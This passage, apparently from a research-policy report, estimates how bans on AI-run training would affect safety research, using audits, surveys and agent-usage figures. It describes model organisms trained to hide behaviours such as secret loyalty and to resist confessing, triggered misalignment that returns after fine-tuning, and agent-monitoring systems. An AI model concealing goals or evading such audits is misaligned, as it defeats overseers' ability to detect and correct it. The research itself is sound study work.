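The proportions can also be reversed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, networks that imitate one part of a model using only a few active features at a time. Its published experiments used 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, mostly to train transcoders and to store activations for probes. Fitting the probes afterwards took several thousand CPU-hours.

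The transcoder researchers used Claude Code to help write and review their code, so their project was AI-assisted, even though people directed it. Under strict Version 4, they would have had to give up either the AI help or the transcoders. Under the lenient form, they could have kept both only if a transcoder counts as a small analysis tool.

Compute alone is a poor way to draw that line. A 12-hour autoencoder takes at least nine times as long to train as one of the misaligned models above, so any compute limit that allowed the autoencoder would also allow the misaligned model. The lenient rule would have to define its exception by what a trained network is for, and inspectors would have to check that the network is used only for analysis.

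Published tools could reduce the loss. Even under strict Version 4, an agent can use someone else's autoencoder on the model it was made for. But the agent could not move to a new model that has no published autoencoder, or test a better design.

### Audits that rely on deliberately flawed models

An auditor can search any model for hidden flaws without training it. But if the audit finds nothing, the researcher can't tell whether the model is safe or the auditor missed something. A model organism solves this because its makers know which flaws the auditor should find.

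For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3, a published model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of discouraging the model from confessing it.

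1. Teaching the behaviour: some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way.
2. Discouraging confession: an automated system pressed each model to reveal its secret. The researchers then trained the model to resist, either by imitating answers that revealed nothing or by learning from both good and bad answers.

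After that, the experiment needed only inference. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each pairing of model and tool set. When its only tool was ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

A tool that made the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, without the usual chat format, raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Giving the agent a tool that steered the model towards honesty instead lowered the rate to 22.3%, and summaries of Petri audits lowered it to 30.9%, although they helped with some behaviours. Without the hidden answers, nobody could have measured which tools helped.

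The training method also affected the results. The raw-text tool succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models taught with invented documents, but helped much less on models taught with conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) considered 33 model organisms across seven base models and found signs of narrow training in model activations. An auditor that performs well on such models may therefore be detecting traces of artificial training that a naturally arising flaw would not leave.

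Under Version 4, agents could keep using the 56 published models, but the models would become less useful over time. Developers who repeatedly adjust a tool against the same models may end up with one that works only on those models. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced this risk by developing their tools on 12 of the models and testing on all 56. Studying newer base models, subtler flaws or different training methods would require new organisms.

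Researchers can test audits without training anything in two ways. They can secretly instruct a fixed model to act as if it were flawed, but this tests whether an auditor can uncover an instruction, which may be easier than uncovering a trained habit. They can also compare how much bad behaviour different auditors draw out of ordinary models, as BLOOM-WILT does, which shows which auditor finds more but not how much all of them miss.

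### How common each kind is

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the closest thing to a census of the field. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last 2026 conference, which is still to come. The model identified 2,328 safety papers and put each in one of 17 categories.

The categories describe subjects rather than methods, so estimating the share that needs training requires an assumption about each category. The table groups the categories and uses the same assumptions throughout.

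| Categories | Papers | Assumed loss, lenient Version 4 | Assumed loss, strict Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, model organisms | 462 | 100% | 100% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 30% | 55% |
| Adversarial robustness, safeguards, monitoring, control, scalable oversight, scheming, multi-agent safety | 802 | 50% | 50% |
| Red-teaming, tests of dangerous capabilities, biological risk, theory, governance, strategy, AI welfare | 407 | 10% | 10% |
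| All safety papers | 2,328 | 47% | 54% |

Another survey gives some support to the figures for interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, lists 202 outputs on understanding the inside of models. About 17% are in areas that study training or its effects, such as how abilities develop during training. Another 22% concern sparse coding, mainly autoencoders, and 15% concern lie detection and similar work that often fits probes. Strict Version 4 would threaten all three groups, which make up 54% of the outputs. The lenient form would threaten 28% if half of the sparse-coding work used tools small enough for its exception.

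The 50% for mixed categories is a guess. Research on adversarial robustness, for example, is mixed because it includes both training models to resist deceptive inputs and finding such inputs for existing models. If the guess were 25%, the lenient total would be 39% and the strict total 46%. At 75%, they would be 56% and 63%.

Applying the same assumptions to Arb Research's list gives lower totals, 37% under the lenient form and 43% under the strict form. The list has 772 entries, excluding its separate lists for individual companies, and 183 of them are on evaluations and 65 on theory. The same work can appear under several headings, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, so the entries are not all distinct. A reader also found three entries with invented titles, too few to affect the totals.

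Both surveys leave out much of the field. The conference count excludes blog posts, workshop papers and unaccepted preprints, where much safety research appears. It also depends heavily on what counts as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that an earlier study classified as safety, *Whose Safety?* (2026) put only 27% in that category. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning.

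Counting papers also gives a small project the same weight as a large one. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on training models to behave better, mostly on post-training teams at AI companies. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering models and 5 to 50 on AI control. Weighting by number of people instead would probably raise training's share above 54%.

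Sorting papers by subject also doesn't show how often one kind of research relies on another. The conference count includes only five papers mainly about model organisms, but researchers in auditing and interpretability use model organisms too, so a ban on making them would affect many more than five papers.

### The dispute over fixed-model work

The main argument for using fixed models is speed. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes an approach whose supporters expect steering and probes to quickly produce useful monitoring and control tools that measurably affect problems such as hidden goals. Supporters of safeguards hope to prevent harm even when the underlying model remains flawed. If both groups are right, the lenient Version 4 would keep much of the most urgent work, though neither position implies that such tools could replace training altogether.

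Sheshadri and colleagues give the strongest argument for training new models during research. They argue that answering basic questions about auditing agents requires testing the agents on many different problematic models, and that earlier work supplied too few. Their argument applies to research on diagnosing models as well as repairing them, because testing an auditing method requires models whose problems are already known.

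Others doubt that safety can be added from outside the model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can behave unsafely even when trained only on safe text, and proposes inserting reflections on safety throughout pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering during pretraining because current post-training safeguards are not robust enough. Testing either approach requires new pretraining runs.

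The consistency-training result supports the case for testing repairs. Consistency training is meant to make a model respond the same way to related prompts, but it can also strengthen a flaw the model already has. An agent limited to fixed models could have suggested the method and predicted this danger, but it could not have checked the prediction.

Fixed-model research can still find flaws, compare existing models and test defences around them. These may be the most important tasks when a dangerous model is already in use. But this research depends on models that somebody else has trained. Under Version 4, a separate team that uses no AI assistance could keep publishing new model organisms and repaired models. AI agents could audit these models, but only as fast as the team produced them.

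## How much of the work inside AI developers is running training?

In 2024, organising and watching experiments probably took between 7% and 18% of AI researchers' working time. The share tied to training rises to between 28% and 66% if it includes work on the code and data for training runs and analysis of the results. Both ranges are based on interviews with eight people and rough assumptions, because no AI developer appears to have published measured hours. Agents have since taken over a growing part of the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some figures on what the agents do.

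### Epoch AI's six phases

OpenAI's categories and Anthropic's rating scale come from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Economists usually track automation with O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks. Its closest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything in the job. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies and grouped them into six phases.

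The right-hand column below codes each phase by its relation to training.

| Phase | What it covers | Relation to training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Needs no run |
| Design | Research ideas, engineering specifications | Prepares for runs, if the idea concerns training |
| Build | Code and datasets | Prepares for runs, among other things |
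| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Starts and watches runs, among other things |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Partly follows runs |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Needs no run |

Of the six phases, one includes training runs, three can prepare for or follow them, and two don't need them. The phase that includes them, Run, is only partly about training. Its first subdivision covers watching both training and evaluation runs, the second covers keeping computing clusters healthy, and the third covers keeping models available to users, which is inference.

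Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development (pretraining, post-training and inference), which would have suited a frozen-model rule better. It decided against this because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear under several stages, and others would fit none. An inspector enforcing Version 4 (no training) would have the same problem, since a program that loads data or measures results often works for both new and existing models.

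*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an older report for Epoch AI, gives a finer breakdown. The eight AI researchers and engineers Owen interviewed described ten kinds of work between them.

- Starting or watching training (2): organising runs across many machines, and monitoring them.
- Preparing for training or following it (5): detailed planning, writing prototypes, improving the performance of existing systems, debugging, and analysing results.
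- No training needed (3): high-level planning, communication, and studying other people's work.

Neither count measures the share of time spent. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, so a phase may have many tasks just because AI's progress on it is uneven.

### What OpenAI's agents spend tokens on

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the coding-agent tokens used by the company's research organisation according to Epoch AI's classification. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably run monitoring and help with technical problems, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI published the mix as a chart and gave no percentages in the text, so it is easier to tell which categories grew most than by how much.

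Some of the technical help is fixing broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fixing an experiment depends on training only when the experiment involves a training run, and OpenAI's categories don't separate those cases.

Counting tokens also gives the heaviest users the most weight. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. One such heavy user therefore affects the mix about as much as a dozen typical researchers.

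Unlike most of the projects in the earlier sections, OpenAI's research is meant to improve the company's next main model. Its researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a core training run, which produces that model. Version 1 (no successor) would keep the assistant out of the last step, but it could still write evaluations and test ideas on small models.

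### Why tokens understate training

A short command can start a job that lasts many hours. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code and notes, then starts a training run with a 100-token command. The run uses 64 GPUs for 24 hours, or 1,536 GPU-hours. At $25 per million tokens, the agent's writing costs about $5. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the rental price Zhou and colleagues used for Athanor, the run costs about $5,400. The run therefore accounts for 99.9% of the total cost, although the command that started it accounts for only 0.05% of the tokens.

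Tokens spent on monitoring don't measure how much training agents run. An agent that checks a run every ten minutes for a day makes 144 checks, whether the run uses eight GPUs or 8,000. If OpenAI's chart counts only output tokens, as its comment on planning suggests, an agent that reads a long log and replies that all is well adds very little to the count. Athanor's agents, by contrast, used no tokens while they waited. The growth in monitoring at OpenAI could therefore come from more runs, longer runs or more frequent checks.

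Hours of agent time are also a flawed measure, because they don't show how long the agents waited for computing jobs. In Athanor, that waiting took 87% of agent time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 6 to 1 in August for interactive agents, but that covers the whole company, not only its researchers.

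### More experiments and more computing power

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI cautions that its available computing power also grew significantly over the period.

A team can run more experiments without any help from AI by getting more GPUs or making each experiment smaller. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to publish GPU-hours per experiment alongside the number of experiments. It would also have to say how many of them trained a model, since evaluating an existing model can also count as an experiment.

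OpenAI expects computing power to become a bigger bottleneck as others shrink. If so, agents that write experiment code faster will spend more time waiting for GPUs, and the number of training runs will depend more on how managers divide the hardware than on how many runs the agents could prepare. That division can change quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its newest model in August, researchers moved much of the freed GPU time to other models.

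### Watching a run can mean changing it

Engineers often intervene in the training runs they monitor. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team behind OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, spent large parts of the day following graphs of the model's progress. They paused unstable runs, restarted them from saved copies and replaced faulty machines. When the error began to change in a risky way, they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. Moderate-sized runs that last hours or days need similar attention.

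Lowering the learning rate changes a model's final weights, so an agent that does so during a successor's run helps to train the successor, even if a person started the run. Version 1 would have to specify whether the assistant may only report problems or may also fix them.

Version 3 (human launch) has a similar gap. If every restart counts as a launch, a run that fails at night may sit idle until someone wakes up and restarts it. But if restarts don't count, an agent could stop a run, change its settings and continue with an experiment that the person hadn't approved. A workable rule might let agents restart a run only with unchanged settings, though this would delay repairs that need a new learning rate.

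### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate computing power. Anthropic created the R&D Automation Index to track the first of these.

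The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's R&D by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, so at least 64% was at level 3, and none had reached level 5.

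The 26% combines all kinds of R&D, so Claude could have reached it by writing more code, managing more training runs, or both. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal documents for the index, and a failed run probably generates more discussion than one that finishes without trouble. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, the index could give too little weight to training that goes well.

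Anthropic's other classifications don't list training separately either. In June 2026, it divided model building into engineering and research, and put overseeing the training under engineering, along with writing code and setting up infrastructure. For a study of how people use Claude Code, it sorted sessions into nine kinds of work. One category covers running pipelines, which could include training, as well as deploying, configuring and monitoring software.

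In the week from 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. These shares don't distinguish training from inference. But because safety's share is small, company-wide figures mostly describe work to make models more capable and are weak evidence about how much training safety research needs.

Anthropic's oversight figures are relevant to Version 3. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor analysed every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. Such a monitor could hold each training launch until a person approved it. But people now review very little of what the agents do. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of those.

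The Athanor agents launched about 1.2 jobs per agent-hour. If 1% of Anthropic's 30,000 agents started training runs at that pace, people would have to approve about 360 runs an hour. The 1% is only an illustration, but the result suggests that Version 3 would require many more reviewers or a way to approve runs in batches.

### How human researchers divided their time

All eight of Owen's participants said engineering and debugging were important and took a lot of time. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a single fairly complex method. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their accounts suggest these tasks took little dedicated time.

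Only two participants described running experiments as a substantial, separate task. One kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulted the documentation of the program that schedules them. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned this work, probably because starting a small job can take a single command.

Owen showed participants two tasks. One was to implement a well-defined experiment, which included fine-tuning a model, and the other was to fix an error in the timing of GPU operations, which an engineer might do without training anything. Some participants' accounts suggested that an AI able to do such work might automate half of their hours. This is the closest Owen comes to a figure, since he did not measure anyone's hours.

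Better data would require companies to record how their researchers spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and suggest that outside organisations develop the time-tracking software. They expect time tracking to take somewhat more effort than reporting the number of researchers or the distribution of computing power.

### A range for the labour tied to training

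Owen's interviews support a rough estimate of the time spent running experiments. If the two participants who described this as a major task spent 20% to 40% of their time on it, and the other six spent 2% to 10%, the average would be between 6.5% and 17.5%. Some of that time would go to evaluation runs, so the share for training alone would be lower.

A broader estimate also counts work that prepares for a training run or analyses its results. Three of the eight participants focused on training large models, and one evaluated trained models. The other four worked on post-training enhancements, new architectures and algorithms, or interpretability, which may require training. Between three and seven of the eight therefore did work that depended on training.

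We assume that everyone spent 50% of their time on engineering and debugging, 10% on running experiments, 15% on analysing results, and the remaining 25% on planning, reading and communication. The table applies the two proportions to these hours.

| Labour counted | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Organising and watching experiments, including evaluations | 7% | 18% |
| Engineering, running and analysis on projects that need training | 28% | 66% |
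| All work on those projects, including planning and communication | 38% | 88% |

The middle row is the best estimate of labour tied to training, because planning and reading don't require a run. But Version 4 applies to whole projects, so the bottom row better describes the work that would lose AI assistance under that version. Under Version 3, people would take over only part of the work in the top row, since agents could still prepare and monitor the runs that a person starts.

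The ranges probably overstate the share for a whole company, because Owen recruited people who had improved training or inference, enhanced trained models or helped to develop large ones. A company's research staff also includes people whose work is less closely tied to training. OpenAI, for instance, counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. The middle row is well below the 90% of pooled benchmark tasks that require training, but the 90% is a share of tasks, not hours.

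The interviews also predate the agents. Wilmers and colleagues find that Anthropic employees now spend time monitoring groups of agents and building tools to make the agents' work visible. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Some of the time people once spent watching training runs may now go into watching the agents that watch those runs.

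People also still step in often. Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If those interventions came when a run was ready to start, Version 3 would add little delay. If they came earlier, while the agent was writing code, each launch would again interrupt the person and make the agent wait.

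## Can agents answer research questions with fewer training runs, or none?

Agents can often answer a research question with far fewer training runs than they launch, but they can rarely avoid training when the question is about training. In the five training tasks of a recent benchmark, the answers required less than half the GPU time that the available runs would take. The shares in earlier sections, such as the 54% of GPU time that the Athanor campaign used for training, describe what agents did, and their questions may have required less training.

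### Recorded runs on a simulated GPU

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) separates necessary from unnecessary work in nine research tasks with known answers. Each task gives an agent a short brief, scripts, data and a machine with four simulated GPUs (eight in one task). When the agent's script starts a job that a real GPU once ran, the simulator waits as long as the original job took and then returns the recorded results, without occupying a GPU.

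Agents based on eight models, with no special help, spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%. A quarter of the attempts that reached a supported answer took at least twice as long as a careful schedule would have.

Only the 22% affects the number of training runs. Using the idle GPUs would finish a project sooner without making any run unnecessary.

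### Fifty runs to choose an optimiser

In the most wasteful task, an agent must decide which of nine optimisers to adopt for training a small language model. An optimiser passes if training takes no more than 25% longer than with the existing one and the error after 1,000 steps is at least 0.005 lower. The files provide five runs for each candidate and five for the existing optimiser. The 50 runs take 70.6 GPU-hours in total.

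Eight of the nine candidates can be ruled out within half an hour. A careful engineer would stop those eight and finish only the ten runs that still matter, using 15.4 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end. Its answer was correct, but it took 19.0 hours instead of 4.0, and about 78% of the training was unnecessary. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so the project would have looked efficient by an ordinary measure of GPU use. The reserved GPU time cost about $520, and the tokens cost about $2.

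Opus's approach was partly justified, because the task's files specify five runs per optimiser. An agent that started every run but stopped each one once its result was settled would have taken 6.5 hours. The four-hour schedule also has an unfair advantage because its designers knew which candidate would pass, which made it about 9% shorter.

The other training tasks leave less to save.

| Training task | Runs on offer | Runs the answer needs | GPU-hours on offer | GPU-hours needed |
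|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among nine optimisers | 50 | 10, plus the start of 8 | 70.6 | 15.4 (22%) |
| Choose among five optimisers | 18 | 15, plus the start of 1 | 27.8 | 20.8 (75%) |
| The same question with other recorded runs | 18 | 15, plus the start of 1 | 27.8 | 20.8 (75%) |
| Find the best of three optimisers with 95% confidence | 49 | 24 | 31.6 | 15.3 (48%) |
| Choose among seven data filters | 28 | 16 | 10.8 | 6.2 (57%) |
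| Total | 163 | 90 launches | 168.6 | 78.5 (47%) |

Without the nine-optimiser task, the share of GPU-hours needed rises to 64%. Agents also did better than they would have by launching every run. In the data-filter task, a small CPU job shows which filters discard too much text, and no agent trained a model on the output of a filter that failed this check. In an unweighted average of the five tasks, about 34% of busy GPU time went to unneeded work.

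Cutting the launches from 163 to 90 would eliminate almost half of those a person must start under Version 3 (human launch). It would not make any of these tasks possible under Version 4 (no training), because each answer would still need at least 16 launches.

### Planning before launching

When Pakhomov and colleagues told two Claude models to keep every GPU busy until all the runs were finished, unneeded work rose from 21% to 26% of GPU time. It also rose, to 25%, when they gave the agents a job scheduler.

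A planning harness worked much better. Before launching anything, the agent writes a plan that quotes the brief's decision rule and lists every job the rule could require. It labels as checks the jobs that could rule out a candidate with the least compute. A candidate's other jobs run only after it passes its checks. An ordinary program then starts the jobs, cancels those that no longer matter, and wakes the agent only when a result needs judgement.

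One task asks which of several methods can compress a language model's key-value cache, its working memory of earlier text, without losing more than two points on any test. Thirty minutes after Claude Sonnet 5.5 started, one method scored 59.96 on a test, compared with 62.42 for the uncompressed model. Sonnet rejected the method seven seconds later, and the harness cancelled its remaining tests, including one that would have taken 8.1 hours. Sonnet finished the task in 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours without the harness.

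Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the time spent beyond the careful schedules. That time includes idle GPUs and slow evaluations, so the figure doesn't mean 82% less training. The reduction was largest for the Claude models, at about 90%, and was 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

The harness still depends on the agent to decide how much evidence is enough. In the task with three optimisers, only 27 of 48 plans included a check for whether the result was already clear. Seventeen attempts completed all 49 runs. In some of those, the agent had planned a single analysis of the full sample, which is a legitimate statistical design but takes about twice as many runs.

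### What the waste figures can't establish

Pakhomov and colleagues chose the nine tasks because agents wasted time on them. They screened 28 realistic requests and dropped 12 because the waste was too small and two more because a simple instruction largely fixed the waste. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of unnecessary work in ordinary research. They also adjusted the harness using the same nine tasks, so it may work less well on others.

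Four of the nine tasks involve evaluations but no training. Three of these test a published language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the fourth also compares other inference methods. An agent could do all four under Version 4, including the unneeded work.

Every task also has a fixed list of jobs, and the training tasks state a rule for choosing the answer. Much research has neither a fixed list nor a stated rule. When agents search for the highest possible score, as in Athanor, nobody can say in advance which experiment will be the last useful one. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test experiments that an agent invents during its search.

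### Looking up an old result

ComputeWise's agents answered questions about optimisers by replaying old runs instead of training. The oldest large example of this approach is NAS-Bench-101, a lookup table for research on the design of image-recognition networks. Its makers trained all 423,624 networks in a defined family, three times at each of four training lengths. The table covers more than 5 million trained models, according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). Researchers testing a new search method can look up each network's accuracy instead of training it. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes that this opens the field to people without expensive hardware.

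A table is only useful for questions its makers anticipated. NAS-Bench-101 covers one set of small images, CIFAR-10, and networks that repeat one small building block in a fixed layout. According to *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), it also can't be used to evaluate one-shot methods, which train one large network whose parts share weights across many designs. Separate records of finished networks don't show how well these methods work. Later researchers partly got around this by mapping some one-shot designs onto the table.

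Recorded runs for language models are much scarcer. Pakhomov and colleagues examined more than 40 public sources and found only four usable ones, with 698 runs in total. Old results can also become outdated. When the team repeated the cache-compression tests on real GPUs, a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the models, changed the decision.

### Predicting a new result

An agent can also estimate a training run's result without doing the run. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict the effects of 269 proposed changes to programs for eight Kaggle contests. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

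Some errors were large. In one case, the model predicted that stronger regularisation, which restrains the size of a model's weights, would make a dog-breed classifier much worse, but it made the classifier much better. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help an agent decide which experiments to run but can't yet replace them. Their experiments all lasted 15 minutes or less, so the results may not apply to large training runs.

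Models can better predict which changes will work when they have records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the results of earlier experiments from the same research setting. The correlation between its predicted ranking of new changes and the actual ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. When the model could choose only three of 16 candidates to run, having the records reduced its loss from missing the best one by an average of 58%.

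The full collection of 2,653 records took 171,862 H100-hours to produce, about 56 times the GPU time used in Athanor. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such records, even when the experiments gave no improvement. Records of the roughly 40 runs that Opus wasted on rejected optimisers could therefore still be useful to a later project.

Predictions based on records of earlier changes can be wrong when the settings differ. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple statistical method that predicts a change's effect from the most similar earlier changes. It predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted the size of this effect almost exactly without any records.

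Training a predictor for the job can make it much more accurate. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on 497,056 programs and their real output, including error messages and scores. On new programs for the same 17 contests, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best model that was only prompted. Agents that used the predictor got better results with less real execution. They still ran a program whenever the predictor had low confidence or predicted a new best score, so the most important claims still depended on real runs.

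### Using a model that already exists

Published checkpoints are enough to answer questions about how existing models behave. The cache-compression task is an example, because its methods change how a model runs without changing what it has learned.

Existing checkpoints are not enough when the question is what further training would do. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether a bad behaviour that developers have trained away returns when someone fine-tunes the model again. In a model with emergent misalignment, further training on unrelated skills did not bring the behaviour back. When the model had been repaired with one standard method, this training even reduced the share of misaligned answers from 3.62% to 0.88%. In a model whose bad behaviour had a narrow trigger, the same kind of training easily restored the behaviour. An agent with only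 the repaired checkpoints could have guessed at this difference but not tested it.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit them to small models to predict the result of a larger run, which saves compute but not necessarily runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights. They found no law with four hyperparameter settings per model size. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. At that rate, fitting a law to four sizes would take about a thousand runs.

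The smallest of these models trains in under an hour on one GPU, so the method suits Version 2 (size cap). Under Version 3, the method could require hundreds of human launches instead of one.

A scaling law describes a model's average error in predicting text, but researchers usually care about particular abilities or behaviours, which even a good law can predict poorly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a neural network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than a standard formula, but that network also needs training. Safety tests measure particular behaviours too, so a small model's result may not reliably predict a large one's.

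### Prompting or steering instead of fine-tuning

A prompt or a steering vector can sometimes replace fine-tuning as a way to change a model's behaviour. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) compares these methods on five safety-related behaviours. Its own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to clean up the steering vector, had a higher success rate than LoRA fine-tuning on all five. Its success rates ranged from 18% for hallucination to 98% for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and averaged 56.4%. A plain steering vector beat fine-tuning only on sycophancy.

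This comparison probably makes steering look better than it is. The fine-tuned model learned from multiple-choice questions and tended to answer open questions in the same format. The refined vector also depends on an autoencoder, which someone has to train.

Other results on sycophancy are mixed. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, describes steering as about as effective as fine-tuning at raising or lowering sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user challenges it. Steering selected parts of the model cut that rate to 34.4% in one comparison and 25.0% in another, and worked better than an instruction to stay truthful. But *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) says steering methods in general still struggle to outperform prompts, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*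 (2026) reports finding no vector that worked against the same kind of giving in to a user's challenge.

A vector that works on one form of a behaviour may also be weaker on another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested separate vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. In a Llama model, the matching vector could shift factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy by 59. With the vectors swapped, the shifts were 11 and 19 points. In a Gemma model, swapping them made little difference.

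Steering may be weakest when a model has to learn something new. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) finds that fitted steering vectors can match the gains from reinforcement learning in image and video models. But when a model had to learn the faces of six fictional people, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain from fine-tuning. These results don't measure safety, and fitting the vectors required optimisation.

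Even a perfect steering vector can't show whether a training method works. For example, a prompt could not have replaced the training runs in Chen and colleagues' August study.

The table shows what each substitute leaves for Version 4 to forbid.

| Substitute | New training it still needs | Under Version 4 (no training) |
|---|---|---|
| Better planning | Every run that decides the answer | No |
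| Recorded runs and lookup tables | None, if the records cover the question | Yes |
| Prediction by a prompted model | A real run to confirm the prediction | Prediction only |
| Prediction by a specially trained model | The predictor, plus real runs when it is unsure | Only with a published predictor, and without the real runs |
| Published checkpoints | None | Yes |
| Scaling laws | Hundreds of small runs | Only with published results |
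| Prompting and steering | None for prompts or averaged vectors | Yes; only the lenient form allows fitted vectors |

### OpenAI's switch to other models

When a developer restricts one kind of training, its researchers may also turn to another kind. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell 59.2%, after an earlier drop in July. Allocation to other classes rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

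These percentages imply that the other classes already had about 2.9 times as much GPU time as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). Astra's share of the total fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total shrank by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the computing power was redirected rather than shut off.

The figures are good evidence that researchers can quickly switch between models. Most of the GPU time that moved off Astra went to the same kind of work on other models, so a rule that restricts only the newest model could leave a company's total training almost unchanged. But the figures cover only reinforcement-learning workloads, so they can't show whether some researchers switched from training to interpretability or to evaluating fixed models.

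OpenAI's researchers also had little reason to stop training, because they could still train other models and could train Astra in the more secure environments. OpenAI doesn't report whether the experiments on other models answered the questions researchers had meant to study with Astra or used the free GPUs for different projects.

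## How much do AI assistants speed up research work?

By early 2026, AI assistants probably made software developers about 1.2 to 1.5 times as productive. Surveys of researchers and other technical staff give higher figures, with medians from 1.4 to 4 times. No study appears to have timed researchers with and without AI, or to have measured productivity gains in coding separately from gains in running experiments. Any estimate of how much a frozen-model rule would slow research therefore has to rely on figures from software development or on people's opinions of their own work.

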